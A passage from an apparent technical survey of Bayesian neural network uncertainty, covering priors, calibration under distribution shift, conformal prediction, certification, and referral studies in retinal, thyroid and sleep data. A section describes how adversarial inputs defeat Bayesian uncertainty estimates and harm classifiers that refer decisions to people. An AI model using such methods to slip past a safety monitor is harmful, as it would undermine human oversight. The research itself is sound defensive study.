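The earlier example of the repeating pattern also showed a conflict between generalising and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The conflict arises because knowledge that helps a model generalise usually enters the prior as an assumption about all inputs, including those where it may not hold.

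Suppose a harm classifier has learned a rule that a certain kind of action causes harm with a frequency of 0.0001. Under the prior, either the rule holds everywhere, or it holds only for actions like those in the training data and the harm frequency elsewhere is 0.02. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities.

| Prior probability that the rule is only local | Harm probability for an unfamiliar action | Decision at a threshold of 0.001 |
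|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | Act |
| 10% | 0.0021 | Stop |

Adding another million familiar actions would not change either row, and an ordinary test set could not show which prior is better. The more cautious prior's only drawback is that the system stops unnecessarily on unfamiliar actions that follow the rule.

In this example, a model can generalise among familiar actions and still be uncertain about others. But someone had to specify which actions count as familiar, and D'Angelo and Henning note that "out-of-distribution input" has no agreed mathematical definition. They conclude that the conflict between generalising and remaining uncertain about such inputs may make Bayesian networks undesirable for detecting them in practice.

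Later evidence is more favorable to the Bayesian approach when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Bayesian scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs outperformed the corresponding scores from networks with a single set of weights. This result is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's argument, because a method can outperform a single network and still miss many unfamiliar inputs.

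### Images, text and scientific data

It is hard to say what a sensible prior for images would be. Tran and colleagues call their choice of a Gaussian process "essentially heuristic", and their settings for CIFAR-10 are far from anyone's beliefs about images. They used a squared exponential kernel of the form $e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two images, and a typical length scale $\ell$ of 512. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each is scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two random training images is 6,144, which gives a correlation of 0.98 between their outputs. Under this prior, a photograph of a ship and one of a frog should get nearly the same output. The prior still predicted well, but very probably not because it reflected what people know about the objects in the images.

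Choosing a kernel is even harder for text. "Delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" share most of their words, so a kernel that compares wording would make similar risks likely under the prior. A kernel that compares meaning needs a model of meaning, and that model's mistakes would become part of the prior.

A user of a harm classifier must also choose how uncertain the prior should be. In the earlier example of an action that deletes backups, raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 2 would make the system stop instead of act, and both values could look reasonable to the user.

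Scientific problems often come with knowledge that can inform the prior. Cinquin and colleagues tested such a prior on 50 years of carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using a kernel that other researchers had designed for this kind of data. The prior improved the predictions. FSP-Laplace had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the ordinary Laplace approximation and 35.7 for a Gaussian process with the same kernel. But its uncertainty estimates were still not trustworthy, because all the neural networks assumed too little noise, which made their log scores much worse than the Gaussian process's.

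The other test concerned ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, measured by drifting buoys. Cinquin and colleagues built known properties of fluid flow into both the kernel and the network. Their method had roughly half the squared error of the ordinary Laplace approximation (0.017 against 0.032) and the best log score of the methods compared, but the Gaussian process had a lower error, 0.013. When Cinquin and Bamler applied their variational method to 20 buoy measurements, the Gaussian process did better on both measures. They suggest that the kernel already described the physics so well that the network's own tendencies made the predictions worse. With so few data, the exact Gaussian process also takes little compute, which removes the main reason for using a neural network.

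## Benchmark tests on shifted and deliberately altered data

A prior is partly a guess about inputs that the training data do not cover, and shifted-data benchmarks test some of those guesses. Testers train a model on one dataset, alter the test inputs or collect new ones under different conditions, and again compare the model's probabilities with the outcomes.

### Calibration as the shift grows

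*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of this kind. It compared a baseline of an ordinary network with temperature scaling (a correction applied after training), Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and mean-field variational inference. It also tested dropout and mean-field inference on the last layer alone.

Some of the networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The researchers distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, as in CIFAR-10-C. Another network sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics and was then tested on posts about ten other topics. In a dataset of 37 million online advertising examples, the researchers replaced more and more of the categorical inputs with random values.

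Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not persist on shifted data. Temperature scaling's calibration error was low on slightly distorted photographs but much higher on heavily distorted ones. On the shifted advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original on medium and heavy distortions, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights. However, mean-field inference held up best on rotated and shifted digits, although it was hard to train on larger problems. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical advertising inputs were random. The two last-layer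 methods did worse than the ordinary network on distorted photographs.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. It includes BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources. Its members share one set of weights and differ only in how they rescale the rows and columns. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy for ordinary photographs and the most heavily corrupted ones. The last column is the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers.

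| Method | Ordinary, accuracy | Ordinary, ECE | Corrupted, accuracy | Corrupted, ECE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.89 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.88 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.92 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.89 |

The deep ensemble had about 80% less calibration error than the single network on ordinary photographs, but only 36% less on corrupted ones. It was right 57.5% of the time, and if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%.

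### Shifts that occur in practice

In practice, shifts usually come from new places, people and equipment. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. One network had to recognise 182 animal species in pictures from cameras at new locations. Another classified land use in satellite images from other years, and a third predicted star ratings from reviews by new customers.

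To see the direction of the errors, Seligmann and colleagues dropped the absolute value from the ECE formula:

$$\text{signed ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr)$$

A negative value means that the model is mostly overconfident. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, the same calculation gives only −0.011 for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, while the ordinary ECE is 0.039. In these experiments, the two measures usually had nearly the same magnitude because most models erred in one direction for almost all their predictions.

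On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that explore a single peak of the posterior. An ensemble of Bayesian approximations, such as several SWAG models, was only slightly better than a plain ensemble. But when the individual models were already fairly well calibrated, combining them tended to make the predictions underconfident.

Averaging has this effect because it can only lower the confidence in the top answer, relative to the members' average confidence. If $p_m(k)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to category $k$, then

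$$\max_k\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_m(k)$$

If three networks are each 90% sure of their answer in a two-way choice and one disagrees with the other two, averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble a confidence of only 63%. This lower confidence improves calibration if the individual networks are overconfident, but worsens it otherwise.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble does not necessarily make its harm estimate more cautious. If every member assigns an unfamiliar action a harm probability below 0.001, the average is also below 0.001, and a system that permits actions below that threshold will take the action.

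The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles did not improve accuracy on these tasks and almost never improved calibration. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all ended up at the same peak because they started from the same pretrained weights. Mean-field inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, but it was no better calibrated than an ordinary network and was significantly more overconfident on the product reviews. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks, which made it underconfident on the reviews.

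Developers who adapt a pretrained model to a safety task face the same difficulty, because their ensemble members would also share a starting point. Seligmann and colleagues caution that the failure could be specific to DistilBERT. Their comparison also left out methods with function-space priors.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson (2023) tested uncertainty estimates for numerical predictions from images, motivated partly by medical imaging. The benchmark has eight datasets with different kinds of shift. Gustafsson tested many of the most common uncertainty methods and two scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The prediction intervals were often overconfident under shift, meaning they contained the true value less often than they should.

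### Sleep recordings from other laboratories and species

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of Bayesian methods on a realistic problem. Sleep researchers record a rodent's brain and muscle activity for 24 hours, divide the recording into four-second windows, and label each window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The networks learned this labelling from 169 recordings of ordinary laboratory mice.

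The familiar test set had 36 more recordings of such mice. Five other groups of animals, or cohorts, provided the shifted data:

| Cohort | Recordings | Main difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mice with narcolepsy | 28 | Genotype |
| Ordinary mice | 4 | Laboratory |
| Ordinary mice | 6 | Laboratory |
| Mutant mice | 4 | Laboratory and genotype |
| Rats | 8 | Laboratory and species |

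The recordings from other laboratories also used a different type of signal in one of the three channels. Sørensen and colleagues trained two kinds of network, each with roughly a million weights. U-Sleep is purely convolutional, while CNN-GRU passes convolutional features to a recurrent layer that tracks how the signal changes over time.

The study compared nine methods against two baselines, a single network and temperature scaling. Five of the methods appeared in earlier sections: last-layer Laplace, SWAG, mean-field inference, deep ensembles, and SWAG ensembles (MultiSWAG). SWA uses only the average of the weights that SWAG records, and MultiSWA is an ensemble of SWA networks. Variational gradient descent gives every weight a bell curve of the same fixed width and learns only the centres. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to the training steps and keeps some of the resulting networks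 as posterior samples. All the ensembles had ten members.

The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The shifted scores are averages over the five cohorts.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 | 21.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
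| SWA | 7.1 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| SWAG | 6.9 | 19.8 | 6.9 | 19.5 |
| Variational gradient descent | 9.1 | 25.7 | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Mean-field inference | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Langevin dynamics | 7.2 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 19.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 7.0 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| MultiSWA | 6.7 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 20.9 |
| MultiSWAG | 6.6 | 16.5 | 6.8 | 19.3 |

The deep ensemble had the best score on shifted data for both networks, but that score was still more than twice its score on familiar mice. Its gain over a single U-Sleep network is also uncertain, because that network's score on shifted data varied widely between training runs (95% confidence interval 17.5 to 30.9).

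Last-layer Laplace did not change the results at the reported precision, probably because the training set was so large. With 3.5 million labelled windows, the posterior for a small last layer is so narrow that all its samples make nearly the same prediction. The theory of last-layer methods gave reason to expect this problem.

The calibration errors are less encouraging than the Brier scores. Under shift, the ensemble lowered the ECE from 7.7% to 4.7% for U-Sleep, but only from 7.1% to 6.6% for CNN-GRU. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG had a better Brier score than the single network but a slightly higher ECE, 7.2%. Its Brier score therefore probably improved because it was more accurate and separated easy windows from hard ones better. Calibration also varied greatly between cohorts, and some methods became underconfident.

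Sørensen and colleagues then checked whether the uncertainty was useful for particular tasks. They ranked the shifted windows by the entropy of the prediction, kept only the most certain fraction, and averaged the error rate over all possible fractions. For U-Sleep, this average fell from 5.4% with a single network to 2.7% with the ensemble, and for CNN-GRU it fell from 5.5% to 3.6%. Temperature scaling left both figures unchanged.

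Entropy was less useful for other purposes. Two people had independently labelled the recordings from other laboratories, and the averaging methods were no better overall than a single network at identifying windows where their labels differed. The deep ensembles distinguished shifted recordings from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Two older sleep-scoring programs reached 0.86 and 0.88, although both had worse log scores under shift than any method in the table. A program can therefore detect unfamiliar recordings well and still give poor probabilities for them.

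Most of the cohorts are small, and several things changed at once in each of them, so the study can't show which change caused the decline. The labels are also common events, so the results provide little evidence about rare harms.

### Temperature scaling and conformal prediction

Ensembles multiply the compute needed for training, so corrections that don't change the trained network are attractive. For a yes-or-no outcome, temperature scaling replaces the probability $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(z/T)$, where $z$ is the network's output before the sigmoid. The developer chooses the single number $T$ that gives the best log score on held-out data. This temperature is unrelated to the one in cold posteriors.

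On the held-out data, the corrected estimates can't have a worse log score than the originals, because $T=1$ is one of the options. The correction also preserves the order of the estimates for a yes-or-no outcome, so a system that refers its most uncertain cases to a person would refer the same ones.

Using the same value of $T$ for every input causes problems under shift. Suppose familiar inputs need $T=1.1$ and inputs from a new laboratory need $T=3$. For an output of 6, the model fitted to familiar data gives a probability of 0.996, but the correct probability for the new laboratory is 0.88. Ovadia and colleagues note that a developer with enough labelled examples from the new conditions could adjust the predictions to them. But the shift usually happens before anyone has collected those examples.

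On familiar data, Bayesian networks have no clear advantage over such corrections. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, compared the two approaches on 20 small public datasets covering subjects such as credit approval. The corrections included Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, and isotonic calibration, which fits a step function that never decreases. The researchers describe the Bayesian network's performance as competitive, even though the corrected networks had roughly 20% more data to learn from. They used networks with only two hidden layers of four units each, and did not test them on shifted data.

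Conformal prediction offers an actual guarantee. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, include it in their comparison of methods. For numerical outcomes, the developer records the model's absolute errors on $n$ held-out cases and sorts them. With a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $q$, where

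$$q=\text{the }\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest error}$$

With 99 test drives and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error in predicted braking distance. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the interval covers the true distance at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, however bad its own uncertainty estimates are, and for any number of test drives large enough for the required rank to exist.

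Under shift, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors. Suppose the errors on familiar roads are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the 90% interval extends about 3.3 metres on each side. If the standard deviation doubles on icy roads, coverage falls to 59%. If it stays at 2 metres but the predictions are on average 6 metres too short, coverage falls to 9%. The intervals keep the same width in both cases, so their width gives no warning that coverage has fallen.

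Even without shift, the guarantee provides little assurance about rare harms. For a yes-or-no outcome, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of an interval. If 1 action in 2,000 causes harm, a method that always outputs only "no harm" is correct 99.95% of the time, which meets a target of 99.9%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on harmful actions alone. To promise that the method will flag at least 95% of harmful actions, the developer then needs at least 19 recorded harms, which would take about 38,000 actions to collect at that rate.

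### How rankings change with the dataset and the random seed

All these benchmarks suggest that ensembles are usually the best choice, but the methods may rank differently on small datasets than on large ones. Zhan and colleagues trained six methods on 30 to 500 examples from each of five regression datasets, and repeated each training run with 50 random samples of the data. They scored predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical outcomes where lower is better.

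They then estimated the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble:

| Dataset | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 30 | 0.014 |
| Artificial | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 200 | 0.019 |
| Strength of concrete | 200 | 0.450 |

On the artificial data, dropout overtook the ensemble between 30 and 50 examples. On the energy data, the ensemble overtook dropout between 50 and 200 examples. On the concrete data, it was still unclear which method was better even with 500 examples.

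Even when the difference between two methods' average scores is certain, a single comparison may not show it. With 50 artificial examples, dropout had an average score of 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 between samples. If the two scores vary independently, dropout would have the lower, and therefore better, score in only about 73% of single comparisons. Measured coverage varied even more. At the same sample size, the coverage of SWAG's 90% intervals had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, excluding the runs in which its training failed.

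The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and often also which examples it trains on, can matter as much as the method. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated each training run 50 times on six regression datasets and measured how far a single run's CRPS was from the average. For single networks that learn the amount of noise along with the prediction, a run's score was sometimes very far from the average.

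| Dataset | Training examples | Typical error of one run's score | Runs within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 500 | 40% | 14% |
| Bicycle hire in Seoul | 100 | 94% | 6% |

These were the worst training sizes for each dataset, and the instability was lower with either fewer or more examples. Deep ensembles had similar peaks. Dropout was much steadier, with typical errors below 10% on the robot arm and below 20% on the bicycle data. Mean-field inference was usually steady too, but on a protein dataset its training occasionally failed so badly that the typical error reached 560%.

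Training several networks from different starting points and training for longer helped only partly. A modified training objective called β-NLL, which changes how the network learns the noise level, made the scores far more regular. This suggests the usual objective causes much of the instability. The peaks did not appear in classification experiments scored with the Brier score. All the networks had two hidden layers, so larger ones may behave differently.

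BatchEnsemble's results also vary by task. In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiments, it behaved like a single network, and on handwritten digits its members were nearly identical. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that it matched deep ensembles on tables of numerical data and on time series. In one test, they removed the cases with the most extreme values of two inputs from a dataset of Californian house prices and used those cases as shifted data. They scaled prices to between 0 and 1.

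| Method | Typical error under shift | Error implied by the average predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The last column is the square root of the average variance that Blørstad and colleagues report. By this comparison, the single network was overconfident and the deep ensemble was far too uncertain. Yet the single network's intervals had the best coverage on these data. A few very large errors probably account for most of its typical error, and each counts as only one miss when coverage is measured.

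The average over many training runs is the relevant figure for choosing a method. But someone approving a particular system needs to know how its trained model behaves, and neither the average nor results from another run can show that.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Unlike natural shifts, an adversary's changes are aimed at a model's weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each part of the input would affect the network's error.

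Carbone and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that Bayesian averaging protects against these attacks. With $L(x,w)$ as the error of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$, they proved that in the limit of large amounts of data

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\bigl[\nabla_x L(x,w)\bigr]=0$$

Intuitively, real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. The training data determine how the output varies within that part, but not in the directions that lead out of it. In those directions, the output rises for some plausible networks and falls for others, so the slopes cancel when the networks' outputs are averaged.

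In one study, two popular gradient-based attacks failed against Bayesian networks. Across thousands of networks, the more accurate Bayesian ones also tended to be more robust, while the more accurate ordinary ones tended to be less robust. An extension of this work, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), argued that the protection holds even when each sampled network is vulnerable on its own, and reported robustness to attacks that do not use gradients.

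But the prediction can still change as the input moves further, even if the average gradient is zero. Suppose two equally plausible networks have outputs of $4+5t$ and $4-5t$ before the sigmoid, where $t$ is the size of an alteration. At $t=0$ both give the correct answer a probability of 0.98, and their slopes cancel. At $t=1$ the average probability has fallen to 0.63. In practice, the slopes also don't fully cancel, because a system averages a limited number of networks. With 100 independent samples, the remaining slope in any one direction is typically about a tenth of a single network's.

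Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested the claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust to adversarial attacks and found no such robustness. Relatively simple attacks succeeded against networks trained with the leading approximate methods and against networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The researchers also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had reported robustness. The theorem could still be correct for an exact posterior with unlimited data, but no deployed system meets those conditions.

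The attacks also worked against the uncertainty estimates. Feng and colleagues tested whether Bayesian uncertainty could detect altered inputs and inputs of a new kind, and found both uses highly vulnerable. A system that refers decisions to a person whenever its networks disagree may therefore miss an attack.

Calibration describes an average over inputs that nobody has selected to cause failure, so good calibration would not protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Suppose a model assigns a harm probability of 0.0005 to each of a million possible actions, and exactly 500 of them cause harm. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set, but an adversary who finds the 500 harmful actions and submits only those will cause harm every time.

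### What certification can prove

Certification replaces testing with a mathematical proof. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, review methods for ordinary networks, most of which concern local robustness. Let $f_i(x)$ be the network's score for category $i$. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, the network is locally robust within a distance $\epsilon$ if

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon$$

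A successful proof covers every alteration of that size, including ones no tester has thought of. One common technique starts with the range of permitted inputs and calculates upper and lower limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. For a harm classifier, an upper limit of −6.91 on the output before the sigmoid would prove that the estimate stays below 0.001 for every permitted alteration.

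The limits are usually wider than the true range, so this technique may fail to certify a robust network. Complete methods always reach a definite answer but work only on smaller networks. Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that certification in general takes a lot of computation, and they recommend it for settings where safety or security is critical.

A certificate for the network's estimate does not prove that the estimate is correct. If the network gives a dangerous action a harm probability of 0.0001, a certificate would show that it makes the same mistake for every similar action. Certificates also cover only small changes to the input, so one for a mouse recording would not extend to a recording from a rat.

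For a Bayesian network, a safety proof has to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method that looks for ranges of weights within which every network is provably safe, and adds up their posterior probability. The total is a lower limit on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe. The method worked on tasks such as handwritten digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance, for networks with millions of weights, but the largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

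The proof is harder for larger networks because the ranges have to be wider. If the posterior consists of independent bell curves, a range that contains 95% of the probability for one weight extends about two standard deviations on each side of the mean. To contain 95% of the joint probability of a million weights, each range has to extend about 5.4 standard deviations, which makes the limits on the output much looser.

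Proving that a harm is rare also requires covering almost all of the posterior. Suppose the proof shows that certain networks all give an action a harm probability of at most 0.0005, but the rest could give it a probability of 1. If the certified networks make up 95% of the posterior, the average harm probability could be as high as 0.05. Proving that the average is below 0.001 requires certifying at least 99.95% of the posterior.

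## Applied studies of decisions in medicine, driving and language models

Most applied studies use selective prediction to test whether an uncertainty estimate leads to better decisions, which neither a calibration score nor a certificate shows. The model decides the cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty and refers the rest to a person. The studies then measure how many of the model's mistakes are among the referred cases.

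### The curve of error against referrals

Selective prediction goes back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow, and Geifman and El-Yaniv formalised the usual test for deep networks in 2017, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026). The tester ranks the test cases by uncertainty, refers the most uncertain share, and measures the error rate on the rest. If $A_c$ is the set of cases that the model keeps when it decides a share $c$ of them, that error rate is

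$$R(c)=\frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{i\in A_c}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i\ne y_i\}$$

Repeating this for every share gives a curve. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans. If its uncertainty estimates are random, the error rate on the remaining scans stays around 10% however many it refers. If they are perfect, the rate reaches zero after 100 referrals. In a more realistic case, the 200 most uncertain scans might contain 60 of the errors. Referring those 200 leaves 40 errors among 800 scans, or 5%.

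The curve doesn't show what happens to the referred cases. If a doctor gets 10% of the 200 referred scans wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 60. But scans that are hard for the model are often hard for doctors too. If the doctor gets 30% of them wrong, the total is back at 100.

Referring a few uncertain cases can remove many errors when the data are familiar. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that networks for brain tumour scans were right on about 96.3% of all cases, and on 98.0% of the remaining cases after the most uncertain 5% were referred. In 1,000 scans, the 50 referred would include about 18 of the 37 errors. The researchers had no unfamiliar kinds of scan to test, so they present the 5% setting only as a candidate.

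### Retinal scans from another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) reports the most detailed test of Bayesian methods on such decisions. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Band, Rudner and colleagues trained networks on about 35,000 American scans to recognise moderate or worse disease, which about one patient in five had. They then tested the networks on 42,670 other American scans and on 2,929 scans from India, which came from different equipment and were noisier.

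In the table, "errors caught" is the share of a method's errors that fall in the most uncertain half of the scans, calculated from the reported accuracies. Random referral would catch 50%. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India | Accuracy in India, no referral | Accuracy in India, half referred | Calibration error in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
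| Single network | 82% | 55% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 55% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 0.09 |
| Function-space variational | 82% | 63% | 87.6% | 90.7% | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 86% | 70% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 0.08 |
| Mean-field inference | 81% | 75% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 0.13 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 81% | 76% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 0.06 |

Dropout was among the best methods for choosing which American scans to refer, but on Indian scans it did little better than chance. If a clinic in India had used dropout to refer half of all scans to doctors, its accuracy would have risen by 1.3 percentage points. Mean-field inference caught three quarters of its errors on the Indian scans, although its calibration error was as high as the single network's. A clinic that chose its method by calibration error could therefore have chosen dropout, whose referrals were much less useful.

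The usual measure of diagnostic performance, the AUC, did not reveal the problem either. The AUC is the same as the AUROC, and here it measures how well the estimated risks separate patients with the disease from those without it. For dropout it was 0.91 on American scans and 0.94 on Indian ones. Band and colleagues also compared the networks with the minimum standard that Britain's National Health Service sets for automated retinopathy diagnosis, which requires a system to recognise at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it. Only the dropout networks met this standard on American scans, but nearly every method met it on Indian ones. Neither requirement concerns uncertainty, so a system can meet both and still refer the wrong patients.

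When the networks referred 70% of the Indian scans, the AUC on the remaining scans fell to 0.65 for dropout and 0.55 for the single network. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referral by uncertainty was no better than random referral. The error counts support this for dropout and the single network, but the conclusion understates how well referral worked for the deep ensemble, where it caught 70% of the errors.

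The two measures can disagree because the AUC of the remaining patients may fall even when referral works well. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10% of patients a risk of 0.3 and the others a risk of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies everyone as healthy and misses 4.8 cases per 100 patients. Referring the first group catches 3 of them. But the remaining patients all have the same estimated risk, so the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.5.

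Band and colleagues repeated the experiment, using a small set of labelled Indian scans to choose settings such as the learning rate but not to train any network. The referral curves for India improved considerably.

### Disease more severe than any in training

Band and colleagues also trained the networks without any severe cases and then tested them on 3,524 severe cases. All these patients had the disease, so every error was a missed diagnosis.

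| Method | Missed, no referral | Missed after referring the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 480 | about 9 |
| Single network | about 900 | about 120 |
| Deep ensemble | about 900 | about 180 |
| Radial mean-field inference | about 1,690 | about 720 |

Dropout did very well here, and the deep ensemble did no better than the single network. Radial mean-field inference, a variant that draws its random weights differently, missed nearly half of the patients, often with high certainty.

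A clinic would not know which cases are severe, so it could not refer exactly half of them and would have to apply one uncertainty threshold to all patients. With dropout, a random severe scan was more uncertain than a random familiar one in only 35% of comparisons, so a threshold that refers half of the familiar scans would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones. An ensemble of radial mean-field networks best distinguished severe scans from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.80, but it missed 42% of the severe cases that it kept after referring half. This is further evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for testing the decision itself.

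### A fixed policy for thyroid scans

A referral curve shows results at every possible threshold, but a clinic has to choose one in advance. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete policy with preset thresholds. Five networks estimate the probability that a thyroid nodule is malignant. A radiologist reviews the scan if the networks' disagreement, measured by mutual information, exceeds a limit, or if their average probability is neither low nor high. Otherwise, the system suggests no biopsy if the average is low and recommends one if it is high.

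The researchers chose the limits on separate scans, aiming for at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of the biopsy recommendations to be correct. They then applied the policy unchanged to 614 scans from another dataset. The looser disagreement limit lets 80% of familiar scans through to the next step, and the stricter one lets through 50%.

| Result | Familiar scans, looser limit | Other dataset, looser limit | Other dataset, stricter limit |
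|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% | 84% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were correct | 95% | 62% | 77% |
| "No biopsy" suggestions | 443 | 6 | 6 |
| Malignant nodules among these | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration error rose from 0.014 on familiar scans to 0.190 on the other dataset. The networks' predictions also differed more from one another on that dataset, so the policy sent most of those scans to a radiologist. This is appropriate for a safeguard, although it would save a hospital little work. But the system's remaining recommendations were wrong far more often than intended.

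Part of the decline comes from the lower share of malignant nodules, which was 71% in the original data and 38% in the other dataset. A positive result is less reliable when the disease is less common. With the error rates from the familiar scans, this change alone would lower the share of correct biopsy recommendations from 95% to about 83%. The share fell to 62%, so the predictions also got worse. Sadib and colleagues calculate that in a population where 5% of nodules are malignant, only 29% of the recommended biopsies would find cancer, even with the error rates from the familiar scans.

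The 14 missed cancers are 0.4% of all malignant nodules, but 3.2% of the patients for whom the system suggested no biopsy, above the intended 2%. On the other dataset, none of the six patients in this group had cancer, but with so few patients, there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the true rate were 39%.

The study also had too little data to set the limits precisely. The researchers repeated the procedure on five divisions of the original data, using 400 scans each time to choose the limits. The probability limit below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. For a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2, the system could have suggested no biopsy under one division and referral to a radiologist under another.

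Disagreement between the networks was a worse guide to errors than the confidence of their averaged prediction. When the researchers used confidence to choose which scans to refer, the number of cancers in the "no biopsy" group fell from 14 to about 5, with almost the same number of referrals. Many errors on familiar data probably come from ambiguous scans, for which all five networks give a probability near 0.5.

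The benefit of using five networks was also small. With referral by confidence, a single network suggested "no biopsy" for about 9 patients with cancer, and the ensemble did so for about 5. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a similarly small gain on images with a changed resolution. Accuracy on the cases not referred, averaged over all referral rates, was 0.786 with ensemble uncertainty and 0.779 with a single network's confidence.

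### Training a network to be uncertain when it is wrong

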